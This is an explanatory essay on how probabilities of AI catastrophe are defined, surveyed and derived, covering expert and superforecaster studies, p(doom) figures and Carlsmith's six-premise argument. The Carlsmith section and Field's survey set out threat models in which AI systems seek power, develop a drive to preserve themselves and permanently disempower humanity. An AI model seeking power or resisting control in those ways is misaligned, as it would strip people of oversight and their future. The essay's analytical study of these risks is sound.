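# Forecasting the probability of AI catastrophe: the numbers, how they are made, and what evidence should change them

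## What does a probability of AI catastrophe say that a general outlook does not?

Forecasts of AI catastrophe are estimates of how likely artificial intelligence is to cause a global disaster, up to and including human extinction. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) describes two main forms of the worry, that people could turn very capable AI systems into weapons or lose control of them. In May 2023 many leading AI scientists signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Other scientists of equal standing think the danger is close to zero.

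Some people describe their view of AI catastrophe as a general outlook, such as "concerned" or "sceptical", while others give a probability. That probability is a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number. It can't be calculated from past cases, because no such catastrophe has ever happened. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts it with a figure John Graunt worked out in 1662 from London's parish death records, that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six. Anyone with the same records could repeat Graunt's calculation.

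Bets are the usual way to give a credence a meaning. Someone with a 10% credence in rain tomorrow should pay up to 10 pence for a ticket that returns £1 if it rains. A ticket on human extinction is worthless, because nobody would be left to collect. *How to define p(doom) and why it matters*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, replaces the bet with a genie who offers to settle the fate of the world by spinning a wheel that comes up "lose" with probability p. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 30% should accept any wheel with p below 0.3 and refuse any with p above it. The crossover point is that person's credence, though the thought experiment doesn't show how anyone could check it.

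### The four parts of a forecast

"AI will end badly" is too vague a claim to assign a probability to. A usable forecast specifies the event, the date, the condition it assumes and the person or group who holds it. Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, lists some of the things people mean when they leave these out: that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, within 80 to 200 years, soon after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system as able as people across most mental work), or soon after someone builds a system far beyond human ability. One person could reasonably give these very different probabilities.

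Extinction is the simplest event to define, but forecasters still have to set a threshold. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for subject experts and superforecasters, generalists with a documented record of accurate short-range forecasts. The tournament defined extinction as a world population below 5,000, according to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Extinction Tournament*.

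Existential catastrophe is a wider term than extinction, because it also covers any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, including permanent loss of control to AI. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains that the wider term is used because some outcomes with survivors look about as bad as extinction, such as a war after which advanced civilisation never returns, or a totalitarian regime that uses technology to control the whole world permanently. The extra breadth creates a problem for forecasters. Greaves points out that if the definition depends on what humanity actually loses, someone living just after such a takeover could not be certain that it was permanent, and so could not be certain that an existential catastrophe had occurred.

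The forecasting studies define a global catastrophe as an event in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years, which today would mean over 800 million deaths. According to Astral Codex Ten, probably no event in recorded history qualifies, since the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of humanity but did so over decades. A global catastrophe is not necessarily existential, because humanity could lose a tenth of its population and recover. An existential catastrophe could also happen without any deaths, if humanity permanently lost control to AI.

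Researchers also use "catastrophic" for harms below that threshold. In a 2026 study of 272 experts by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, it means at least a million deaths or a financial loss above $100 billion. The experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to reach that level if nobody acts over the next five years. A reader who took "catastrophic" to mean the death of a tenth of humanity would overstate the study's death threshold by a factor of about 800. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* avoids this confusion by asking its panel separately about a catastrophe on that scale and a smaller "AI harm event".

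When people repeat a forecast, they can lose its date as easily as its definitions. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10% "within the next decade". *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quoted the sentence correctly but gave the deadline as 2030 a few lines later. If the risk is the same each year, that error more than doubles the implied annual risk, from about 1% to between 2% and 3%.

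A longer horizon can also change how much people seem to disagree. In a 2023 study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with high and low estimates, called "the concerned" and "the sceptics". Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the result to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The concerned put the probability of AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, while the sceptics put it at 0.1%. For a broader set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, their estimates were 40% and 30%. Karger took this to mean that much of the disagreement is about timing, though some of the convergence may come from including more outcomes as well as extending the horizon.

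The conditions attached to a forecast matter because changing them can raise the probability a good deal without anyone becoming more worried. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament gave AI-caused extinction by 2100 a probability of 0.38%. When the organisers asked again, assuming AGI would exist by 2070, the median rose to 1%. Conditions cause more confusion when they are unstated. Some people who quote a high figure mean the chance of disaster if nobody does much to prevent it, while others have already allowed for regulation and safety research.

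It also matters whose credence is being reported. The experts in that tournament put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the superforecasters put it at about 0.4%, so the tournament did not produce a single estimate. One person can also have two numbers, since King distinguishes the figure someone reaches from their own reasoning from the one they settle on after allowing for what other informed people think.

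### Outlooks, and why nobody can score them

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts, most of them academic researchers, how far they agreed with nine statements. Their answers clustered into two outlooks. One group saw AI as a controllable tool. They thought future systems would have no goals of their own, people could switch them off, and talk of catastrophe was overblown. The other group saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. The two groups hold different beliefs, but the statements include no percentages or deadlines, so someone can agree with two that seem to conflict. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both.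 Someone who puts the risk at 2% and keeps hearing 50% from colleagues could sincerely do so without contradiction.

People who share an outlook can give very different probabilities. The philosopher Toby Ord and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, both count AI among the gravest dangers humanity faces, but Ord puts the probability of catastrophe at 10% and Yudkowsky puts it above 95%. If they could exchange that risk for a 50% chance of catastrophe, Yudkowsky should accept and Ord should refuse.

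Unlike a general outlook such as "quite concerned", a probability can also be used in a calculation. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, defines the event as extinction by AI and then considers what mathematicians might contribute to safety. If they cut the probability by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected saving is over eight million lives.

The other main advantage of a probability is that it can be checked against events. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, writes that the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that experts tend to make predictions too vague to hold them to. Tetlock therefore tied each forecast to an objective measure and a deadline, then waited. After enough deadlines have passed, others can check whether a forecaster is well calibrated. For example, about one in ten of the events to which the forecaster gave a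 10% probability should have happened.

Calibration alone is cheap. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and no help to anyone with washing to hang out. So researchers also use scoring rules, which grade each forecast against what happened. The best known is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

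Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower is better. Suppose one forecaster gives 80% to rain tomorrow and another gives 60%. If it rains they score 0.04 and 0.16, and the bolder one wins. If it stays dry they score 0.64 and 0.36, and the bolder one pays for it. The rule is "proper", which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. Someone who believes q but announces p can expect a score of

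q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

and this is smallest when p equals q. Exaggeration costs points in either direction.

This scoring rule fails when the event is extinction instead of rain. The first term, q(1 − p)², is the penalty for giving too low a probability to something that then happens, and after an extinction nobody is left to impose it. People can only read scores in worlds that survive, where the score is p², and a forecaster minimises that by answering zero. *How to define p(doom) and why it matters* points out that an unscrupulous forecaster can answer 0 every time and will tend to sit at the top of the leaderboard.

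Honest forecasters are hard to tell apart too. If humanity reaches 2100, a forecast of 0.4% will score 0.000016 and one of 3% will score 0.0009. But both groups expected survival, at 99.6% and 97%, so the lower, better score is almost no evidence of better judgement. Astral Codex Ten suggests that everyone in the tournament understood this.

As substitutes, the organisers paid participants for predicting intermediate steps, such as a small pandemic or a limited nuclear exchange, and for correctly guessing other participants' guesses, a method called reciprocal scoring. In his newer project, Tetlock asks AI forecasters about AI disasters of increasing severity, starting at a billion pounds or a thousand lives lost. Harford sees an advantage in this because people can observe the smaller losses and might learn from them about the larger ones. That is uncertain, because good calibration about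 thousand-death accidents shows skill with accidents, and a permanent loss of control to AI may have no small versions to practise on. Reciprocal scoring has a different weakness, since it rewards agreement with people who could all be wrong.

### What the number leaves out

So the probability of extinction has a clear meaning but lacks the track record that makes other forecasts worth trusting, and this strengthens the case for outlooks, which come with reasons. Karger conceded to Rodriguez and Harris that a policymaker will struggle to rely on a "black box number" from a crowd of strangers, and will find it easier to use an analyst's account of the mechanisms. Even an accurate forecast can miss what matters. Harford retells a story about planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast world demand for computing power. They may well have been right about the total, but they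 had not thought about whether people would want mainframes or laptops and game consoles. Similarly, two people can both put the probability of catastrophe at 10% when one fears terrorists with AI-designed weapons and the other fears the AI itself, and they will want different precautions.

A general outlook also includes value judgments. Field asked the experts how soon, if ever, people should build AGI, which a probability of extinction alone cannot answer. A commenter on King's essay imagines Alice and Bob, who both think AI will very probably take control and leave people alive. Alice counts that outcome as doom and puts the probability of doom at 90%. Bob doesn't count it as doom, puts the probability at 5%, and thinks building AI is worth the risk. They expect the same future and disagree about whether it is acceptable, but their different numbers make this look like a dispute about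 facts.

Karger replies to such worries that policy debates already depend on probabilities. People who argue for new rules assume that the risk is above zero and big enough to matter, but they seldom state the probability they are assuming. Once someone does, others can say that they are much more or much less worried, and look for the reason. That seems right, provided the person giving the figure also states the event and the date it refers to.

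### "P(doom)"

P(doom), the most famous figure in this debate, usually comes with neither. The term is an informal name for someone's probability that AI leads to an existential catastrophe. Its first known use is in a May 2009 LessWrong comment by the programmer Tim Tyler, who wanted to know why people kept overestimating it and suspected that doom was good marketing. The term remained a private joke among AI researchers and the "rationalists" around that forum until it spread widely in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and prominent scientists began to warn of the dangers. By October 2026, after Hubinger's post and the September headlines, Harford had called the term "suddenly mainstream".

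The term "P(doom)" is widely used, but its meaning is still unclear. Scribner notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. A comment on *Taboo P(doom)*, another LessWrong essay, adds that some readers hear "the probability that we are doomed", as though the question were whether disaster is already inevitable.

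King's harsher complaint is that P(doom) has become a "shibboleth", a password that identifies members of a group. King thinks some people quote a high number to show which side they are on, and their opponents respond with the label "doomer". King is speculating from many arguments on Twitter, though Field also saw the online debate turning "tribal". If King is even partly right, the numbers deserve less trust, because people who chose a figure to show allegiance have little reason to change it when the evidence changes.

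Defenders of the term accept that it sorts people and think this is useful. *In partial defence of p(doom)* describes asking staff at leading AI companies for their number. An answer below 1% suggests that the person does not know the arguments and needs to hear them. If the answer is 80%, the conversation can go straight to what someone in that job should do. A rough figure is enough for this purpose, and "not worried" or "very worried" would work nearly as well.

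## What probabilities have been given, and for which events?

Published estimates of the risk from AI range from below 0.01% to above 99.9%. This range exaggerates the disagreement because many of the people giving estimates were answering different questions, but estimates differ widely even when the question is the same. Most of the group estimates come from four studies.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2022 tournament, in which 89 experts and 80 superforecasters spent four months trying to persuade each other and ended about as far apart as they began. They stopped revising their answers on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The experts came from several fields, but the expert figures for AI below are the medians of the AI specialists alone.

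The research group AI Impacts ran a much larger survey in autumn 2023. According to its *FAQ*, the group wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. The group ran another round in 2024, but the FAQ still lists the results as "coming soon", so the latest figures are three years old.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. In late 2025, experts completed three rounds of the Delphi method, in which they answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then change their answers. For each risk within their expertise, they divided 100% among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

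The newest figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a project of the Forecasting Research Institute. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and technologists. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer, for comparison. Surveying the same panel each month should show whether opinions change as AI does. Wave 9, on major risks, ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

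The table also includes forecasts from eight individuals and a small survey of attendees at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the field of existential risk. "None" means the forecaster stated no condition or time horizon.

| Event | Horizon | Condition | Respondents | Date | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | None | AI experts in the tournament of Karger and colleagues | 2022 | Median 3% |
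| AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | None | Superforecasters in the same tournament | 2022 | Median 0.38% |
| AI causes a global catastrophe (over 10% of people die within five years) | By 2030 | None | Both tournament groups | 2022 | Medians 0.35% (experts), 0.01% (superforecasters) |
| AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Within 100 years | None | 655 of the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | Autumn 2023 | Mean 14.4%, median 5% |
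| One kind of AI risk causes over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible harm | By late 2030 | No new AI-specific safeguards | Experts consulted by Saeri and colleagues | Late 2025 | Mean of at least 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| Extinction or permanent human disempowerment, from any cause | Before 2100 | None | 59 summit attendees | February 2026 | Mean 34%, median 25% |
| An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | By the end of 2050 | None | LEAP experts, superforecasters and public | May–June 2026 | Medians 62%, 70% and 35% |
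| AI causes a global catastrophe | By 2030, 2050 and 2100 | None | LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | Medians 0.3%, 2% and 5% |
| AI wipes out humanity | None | None | Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta | April 2024 | Below 0.01% |
| "Doom", on several definitions | None | None | Scott Aaronson, computer scientist | October 2026 | 5–50% |
| AI kills all humans | Within a decade | None | Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | Above 10% |
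| Existential catastrophe | None | None | Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate and AI pioneer | June 2024 | 10–20%, or above 50% before allowing for others' views |
| "Things go really, really badly" | None | None | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | September 2025 | 25% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future | Ten years after powerful AI | Someone builds powerful AI | Paul Christiano, safety researcher | April 2023 | About 50% |
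| "Doom" | None | Someone builds artificial superintelligence | Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK's AI Safety Institute | October 2026 | 50% |
| "Doom" | Within 100 years | None | Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | 2024 | 99.9% to 99.999999% |

### What the individuals leave open

Hubinger's statement is the clearest of the eight about its event and deadline, but the figure that Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes is only a lower limit. Someone who puts the probability at 11% or at 60% could give the same figure. Hubinger added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. This suggests that the figure allows for safety work going badly, but it isn't clear how far it would fall if the work went well.

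Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" with AI, but didn't specify what that would involve. Windows Central reports the figure as his answer to a question about AI ending in disaster, then describes it as the chance of "AI dooming us all". His own phrase could also cover a dictatorship or a collapse in employment. The forecast also has no deadline, so there is no date by which it could be judged wrong.

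LeCun called the danger less likely than an asteroid wiping out humanity. The comparison suggests a low probability but doesn't specify a time period, which matters because an asteroid strike is far more likely over a million years than over a century. Irving's 50% is conditional on superintelligence and also has no time limit. Someone who thought superintelligence unlikely this century could agree with that estimate and still expect humanity to reach 2100 safely.

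One of Hinton's two figures is his estimate before allowing for other people's views, and the other is his estimate after, a distinction Isaac King drew. News reports that quote only one figure can make Hinton sound much more or much less worried than the other would.

One person's estimate can vary widely with the event being forecast, even when their views about AI stay the same. Aaronson's range of 5% to 50% depends on what counts as doom and includes cases where people destroy themselves and AI is only part of the cause. Christiano gave about 20% for an AI takeover and about 50% for any outcome in which humanity irreversibly spoils its future in the decade after it builds powerful AI.

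Yampolskiy's range implies a chance of survival between one in a thousand and one in a hundred million. Measured this way it is the widest range of all, though it looks narrow as a probability of catastrophe. It is hard to imagine what evidence about an unprecedented event could distinguish between its two ends.

### How much definitions explain

LEAP offers the cleanest test, because the same panel gave estimates for two very different events with the same deadline. The median expert put a global catastrophe from AI by 2050 at 2%, and the "AI harm event" by 2050 at 62%, or 31 times as much. A single airliner crash can kill more than the 50 people that the smaller event requires. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, respondents most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. The deadline matters nearly as much as the event. The experts'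 median for a global catastrophe rises from 0.3% by 2030 to 5% by 2100, a factor of about 17. (Both sets of figures assume nothing about the pace of AI progress, which the institute asked about separately.)

Which group gives the higher probability can depend on the event. Superforecasters gave the smaller harm event a 70% chance, compared with the experts' 62%, but in 2022 their figure for extinction was about an eighth of the experts'. This comparison is only suggestive because the people and years differ, but it fits the idea that superforecasters expect serious accidents and doubt that these will lead to human extinction. Their 2022 forecasts also fit this idea, since they gave AI a 2.13% chance of causing a global catastrophe by 2100, more than five times their figure for extinction.

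The Delphi results look alarming beside these. The experts consulted by Saeri and colleagues gave the dangerous capabilities of AI systems a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030, and AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks 21%. This is partly because an outcome can count as catastrophic without any deaths. MIT FutureTech's severity scale also includes "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in" and a global breakdown of truth and trust. The $100 billion threshold is also within reach. The Forecasting Research Institute cites FBI data showing nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. Five years at that rate would just pass the threshold, if an expert added the years together and attributed nearly all the losses to AI.

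This estimate also depends on the assumed safeguards. It was 21.5% when Saeri and colleagues asked the experts to assume no new safeguards, and 12% when they asked them to assume "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts. The researchers kept their description of those efforts short, and they acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies.

It is tempting to combine the 24 risks into one total. If 18 of them each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be

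1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

Saeri and colleagues warn against drawing such conclusions, because they did not ask for the combined probability and the outcomes are probably correlated. The categories also overlap. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would fit under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

The Delphi figures are means, while the tournament and LEAP figures are medians. A minority of very high answers raises a mean but hardly moves a median, which is how the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts could have a mean of 14.4% and a median of 5% on the same question. The Delphi study's 21.5% and LEAP's 0.3% are therefore different statistics, as well as probabilities of different events.

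Even so, the definitions don't fully explain the Delphi numbers. LEAP's experts gave a one-in-four chance that their harm event, if it happens, will come by 2031. Multiplying this by their 62% gives roughly 16% by 2031. Their event has the same $100 billion threshold as the Delphi study's and a far lower threshold for deaths, so on those two measures it should be easier to reach. Yet the Delphi experts gave 21.5% to one category of risk alone, and by a slightly earlier date. The intangible harms and the use of mean estimates may explain the difference, or the Delphi panel may have been more pessimistic.

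Some estimates differ widely even when forecasters are given the same wording and deadline. The tournament's experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of 35 on the probability of AI causing a global catastrophe by 2030. In the 2023 study of the concerned and the sceptics, the two groups differed by a factor of 250. Differences in definition explain much of the gap between one panel's 62% and 2%, but they can't explain these disagreements.

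LEAP's 0.3% is close to the 0.35% that the tournament's experts gave in 2022 for the same event by the same date. But LEAP's 2026 panel was forecasting a period of about four and a half years, compared with more than eight for the tournament, so its estimate implies about one and a half times the annual risk. A difference of that size could come from the choice of experts, since the two panels were different.

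### Percentages, odds and other effects of wording

Changing how people wrote down their answers had the largest effect in any of these studies. The tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates, who put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 2%. In a follow-up, the organisers showed people from the same sample a list of ten events with their odds, such as dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), then asked them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median answer for AI-caused extinction was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower than 2%. For extinction from any cause, the median fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

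It isn't clear which answers are closer to what people believe. Asking for a percentage may lead people to think of whole numbers between 0 and 100, while showing them a list of rare events may draw them towards tiny probabilities. The follow-up also changed both the format and the examples. To separate the effects, researchers could show one group rare events written as percentages and another group common events written as odds.

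Experts may be less easily swayed than the public, most of whom had probably never needed a number for human extinction before. AI Impacts argues that the result does little to undermine its survey. A researcher who believed 0.0001% and felt obliged to enter a whole number would presumably put 0% or 1% rather than 5%. Many respondents gave 10% or more, which would be a strange way to express a minuscule chance. Those who had thought a lot about the subject, and had more time to come across comparisons with rare events, gave numbers similar to or somewhat higher than those of the rest.

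These are good reasons to doubt that researchers are off by a factor of 600,000. They are weaker reasons to doubt an error of a factor of five or ten, which someone could easily make by choosing 5% as a respectable way to say "unlikely but serious". Forecasters may also borrow numbers from each other. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, and four of them were exactly 5%. The superforecasters had the same list and still ended at 0.38%, so it can't have determined everyone's answer.

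AI Impacts has found smaller effects among researchers. It randomly assigned respondents to different versions of its extinction question. In 2023, those asked about "future AI advances" causing extinction or similarly severe disempowerment gave a median of 5%, while those asked about the same outcome caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" gave 10%. The second figure should not be higher than the first, because a catastrophe caused by loss of control over AI is one kind of catastrophe caused by AI. Each respondent saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the two medians can't both represent the same coherent opinion.

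Perhaps naming a mechanism makes disaster easier to imagine. The size of the effect is uncertain, because people like round numbers and a slight shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%. The means were closer, at 16.2% and 19.4%. The 2022 round produced the same medians, so the difference probably isn't due to chance in one sample. Adding "within the next 100 years" to the broader version left the median at 5%. Respondents may think nearly all the danger is in this century, or they may have paid little attention to the deadline.

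The same researchers were much less consistent about when AI would overtake people. Their median date for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047, but their median date for the full automation of every occupation was 2116. A 69-year gap is hard to defend, even though the two milestones are not identical.

Forecasts can also be misreported after people have answered. One LEAP question described several scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked what share of the panel would eventually choose each as the best match. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported the answers as probabilities. After criticism, recorded in the comments on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), it changed the text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the "rapid" scenario. A forecaster who is certain that 23% will choose "rapid" would see almost no chance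 of a majority choosing it.

AI Impacts' headline figure of 5% covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so reporting it as "AI researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction" is a misreading. AI Impacts says it is unclear how much probability respondents put on literal extinction, and some wrote in other outcomes when given the chance. Summaries can also leave out groups of respondents. Saeri and colleagues write that forecasters in the 2022 tournament estimated roughly a 3% chance of extinction from AI, but this was the experts' median, and the summary omits the superforecasters' 0.38%.

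### Who chooses to answer

The 59 people surveyed at the 2026 summit gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. AI Impacts' respondents gave 5% for nearly the same outcome within 100 years. The summit question covered all causes rather than AI alone, which accounts for some of the difference, but the main reason is probably that the summit drew people who had already chosen to work on existential risk. Even these people did not all mean the same thing by their answers. One put extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but thought disempowerment might not make the future bad.

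A milder version of the problem affects the tournament. About 42% of its experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading danger, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts' 3% estimate may therefore not represent the views of AI specialists in general. This doesn't make the estimate wrong, since people who find good evidence of a danger may well join others who worry about it. Karger and colleagues also found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts, so people in such circles may also misjudge how unusual their views are.

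AI Impacts tried harder than most survey organisers to avoid over-representing people worried about AI risk. Its invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, and it paid respondents and sent many reminders. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them. In its worst-case calculation, which assumes that everyone who dropped out or skipped the question was among the least concerned, the median is still 5%.

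That calculation covers people who started the survey, and 85% of those invited never did. Taken alone, the replies show only that at least about 7% of the researchers invited put the risk at 5% or higher. The evidence for extending the result to the rest is indirect, and the best of it is a comparison within the sample. Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. Strong fears about extinction are unlikely to be why they took part, so the survey's median does not seem to come from a worried minority.

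Some groups were less likely to reply, and the resulting errors don't all skew the results in the same direction. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had done their undergraduate studies in Asia were also under-represented, and they gave higher medians for extinction or disempowerment. AI Impacts considers both effects small. It has less evidence about people who refuse on principle. In 2024 it asked those who declined to take part for their reasons, and only 12 gave them. Two of the 12 declined partly because they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research.

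The Delphi study has a different kind of selection, because its experts rated the severity of risks only in their own field. Experts who have spent years studying a danger may know it best, but they may also have chosen it because it seemed grave. When Saeri and colleagues let all the experts name their top three concerns from the full list, overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth, although it had ranked twentieth in the specialists' severity ratings.

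Public statements are the least representative source, because the people who make them aren't sampled and a striking number is more likely to make the news than a dull one. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on overseeing advanced AI, said publicly in September 2026 that extinction or something similarly bad could come in the next few years, and that more senior staff at AI developers are generally more concerned. Axios quotes no figures from Marks to support this. A simple way to check would be an anonymous survey asking employees at each level how likely a defined event is by a set date.

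## How is an argument about AI turned into a number?

A survey answer of 5% doesn't show how the respondent reached it, but a few forecasters have shown their working. They split the claim into steps, give each step a probability and multiply the probabilities. The best-known example is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that, by 2070, people would lose control of AI systems and this would cause an existential catastrophe.

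### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS ("advanced, planning, strategically aware") systems. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans to achieve objectives, and they understand the world well enough to account in those plans for what they would gain from power over people. Power helps with almost any objective, so a system whose objectives differ from what its makers intended may have a reason to seek power even though nobody intended it to.

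Carlsmith gave each premise a credence:

1. By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build APS systems: 65%.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that together do more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
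5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe: 95%.

Each figure assumes that all the earlier premises are true. In symbols, where the vertical bar means "given":

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × … × P(6 | 1 to 5)

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5.1%

Readers can easily forget that these probabilities are conditional. For example, the 40% for premise 5 applies only if AI systems have already sought power and done a trillion dollars of damage.

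Carlsmith gave reasons for every figure. Premise 2 got 80% rather than 100% mainly because narrow systems, which don't plan, might be able to do most of the useful work. The third premise was the hardest to judge. Carlsmith expected perfect alignment to be very difficult, but a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets, and ordinary testing should reveal many problems before deployment. On premise 5, a trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and far short of the defeat of humanity, but a world that had failed to prevent that much damage would be in serious trouble. These reasons are sensible, but someone could accept all of them and still write 30% or 50% instead of 40%.

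Small changes like that matter because the errors multiply. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five premises raises the final probability from 5% to 12%, and subtracting ten lowers it to 1.8%. Few people could confidently say whether their credence in such a claim was 40% or 50%, yet shifts of that size produce nearly a sevenfold range. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the final probability ran from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

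The total is most sensitive to the premises with the lowest probabilities. Raising premise 3 from 40% to 50% increases the total by a quarter, while raising premise 6 from 95% to 100% increases it by about a twentieth. A reader who wants to improve the estimate should therefore spend the most time on how hard alignment is and on whether people could contain a serious failure.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to above 10%, without publishing new figures for the premises. Raising the first two premises to 100% and leaving the rest unchanged would give 9.9%, so most of the increase could have come from faster AI progress alone, or equally from more pessimism about alignment. A reader in late 2026 has seen over five more years of AI progress than Carlsmith had when he chose 65% for premise 1, and will probably choose a higher number.

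Carlsmith regarded the product as a lower bound, because AI systems could cause a catastrophe without all six premises being true. For instance, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive to do so. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. The estimate also leaves out catastrophes in which people deliberately use AI to seize power or do harm.

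### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the report and give their own probabilities. Carlsmith's page *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) lists a dozen published reviews, including several by philosophers. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was one of the most pessimistic reviewers, and his *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* includes a probability for each premise.

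Later the forecasting company Good Judgment asked 21 superforecasters the same questions, first individually and then as a team. Carlsmith summarised their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The table gives their median answers from May 2023.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% | 85% |
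| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| 3. Alignment much harder than misalignment | 40% | 58% | 90% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 95% |
| 5. Permanent loss of human power | 40% | 5% | 95% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 100% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% | 69% |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did and the fourth a lower one, and these differences nearly cancel. Multiplying their probabilities for the first four premises gives a 10% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster caused by power-seeking AI, compared with Carlsmith's 14%. Almost all the disagreement is about what happens after such a disaster, which Carlsmith thought was eight times as likely to end in permanent disempowerment. Similarly, superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI a much higher chance of causing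 a global catastrophe than of causing extinction.

The gap on premise 6 is partly a disagreement about values, like Alice and Bob's over whether an AI takeover counts as doom. Carlsmith gave this as another reason not to defer to the superforecasters on that premise. If they had used his 95%, their product would have been 0.5%.

When the superforecasters estimated the whole claim directly, their median was 1%, about five times the 0.2% that comes from multiplying their medians for its parts. They also put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40%, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, if AGI arrived by 2070, at 6%. Multiplying these gives 2.4%. This covers catastrophes up to 2200 rather than 2070, so it may be consistent with the 1%, but someone quoting "the superforecasters' estimate" could choose 0.2%, 1%, 2.4% or 6%.

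None of this changed Carlsmith's mind much. The written reviews didn't persuade him, and he wasn't sure how far a good record on short-range questions carries over to forecasts about 2070. He still accepted that he had to lower his estimate a little, because higher numbers from the superforecasters would have raised it.

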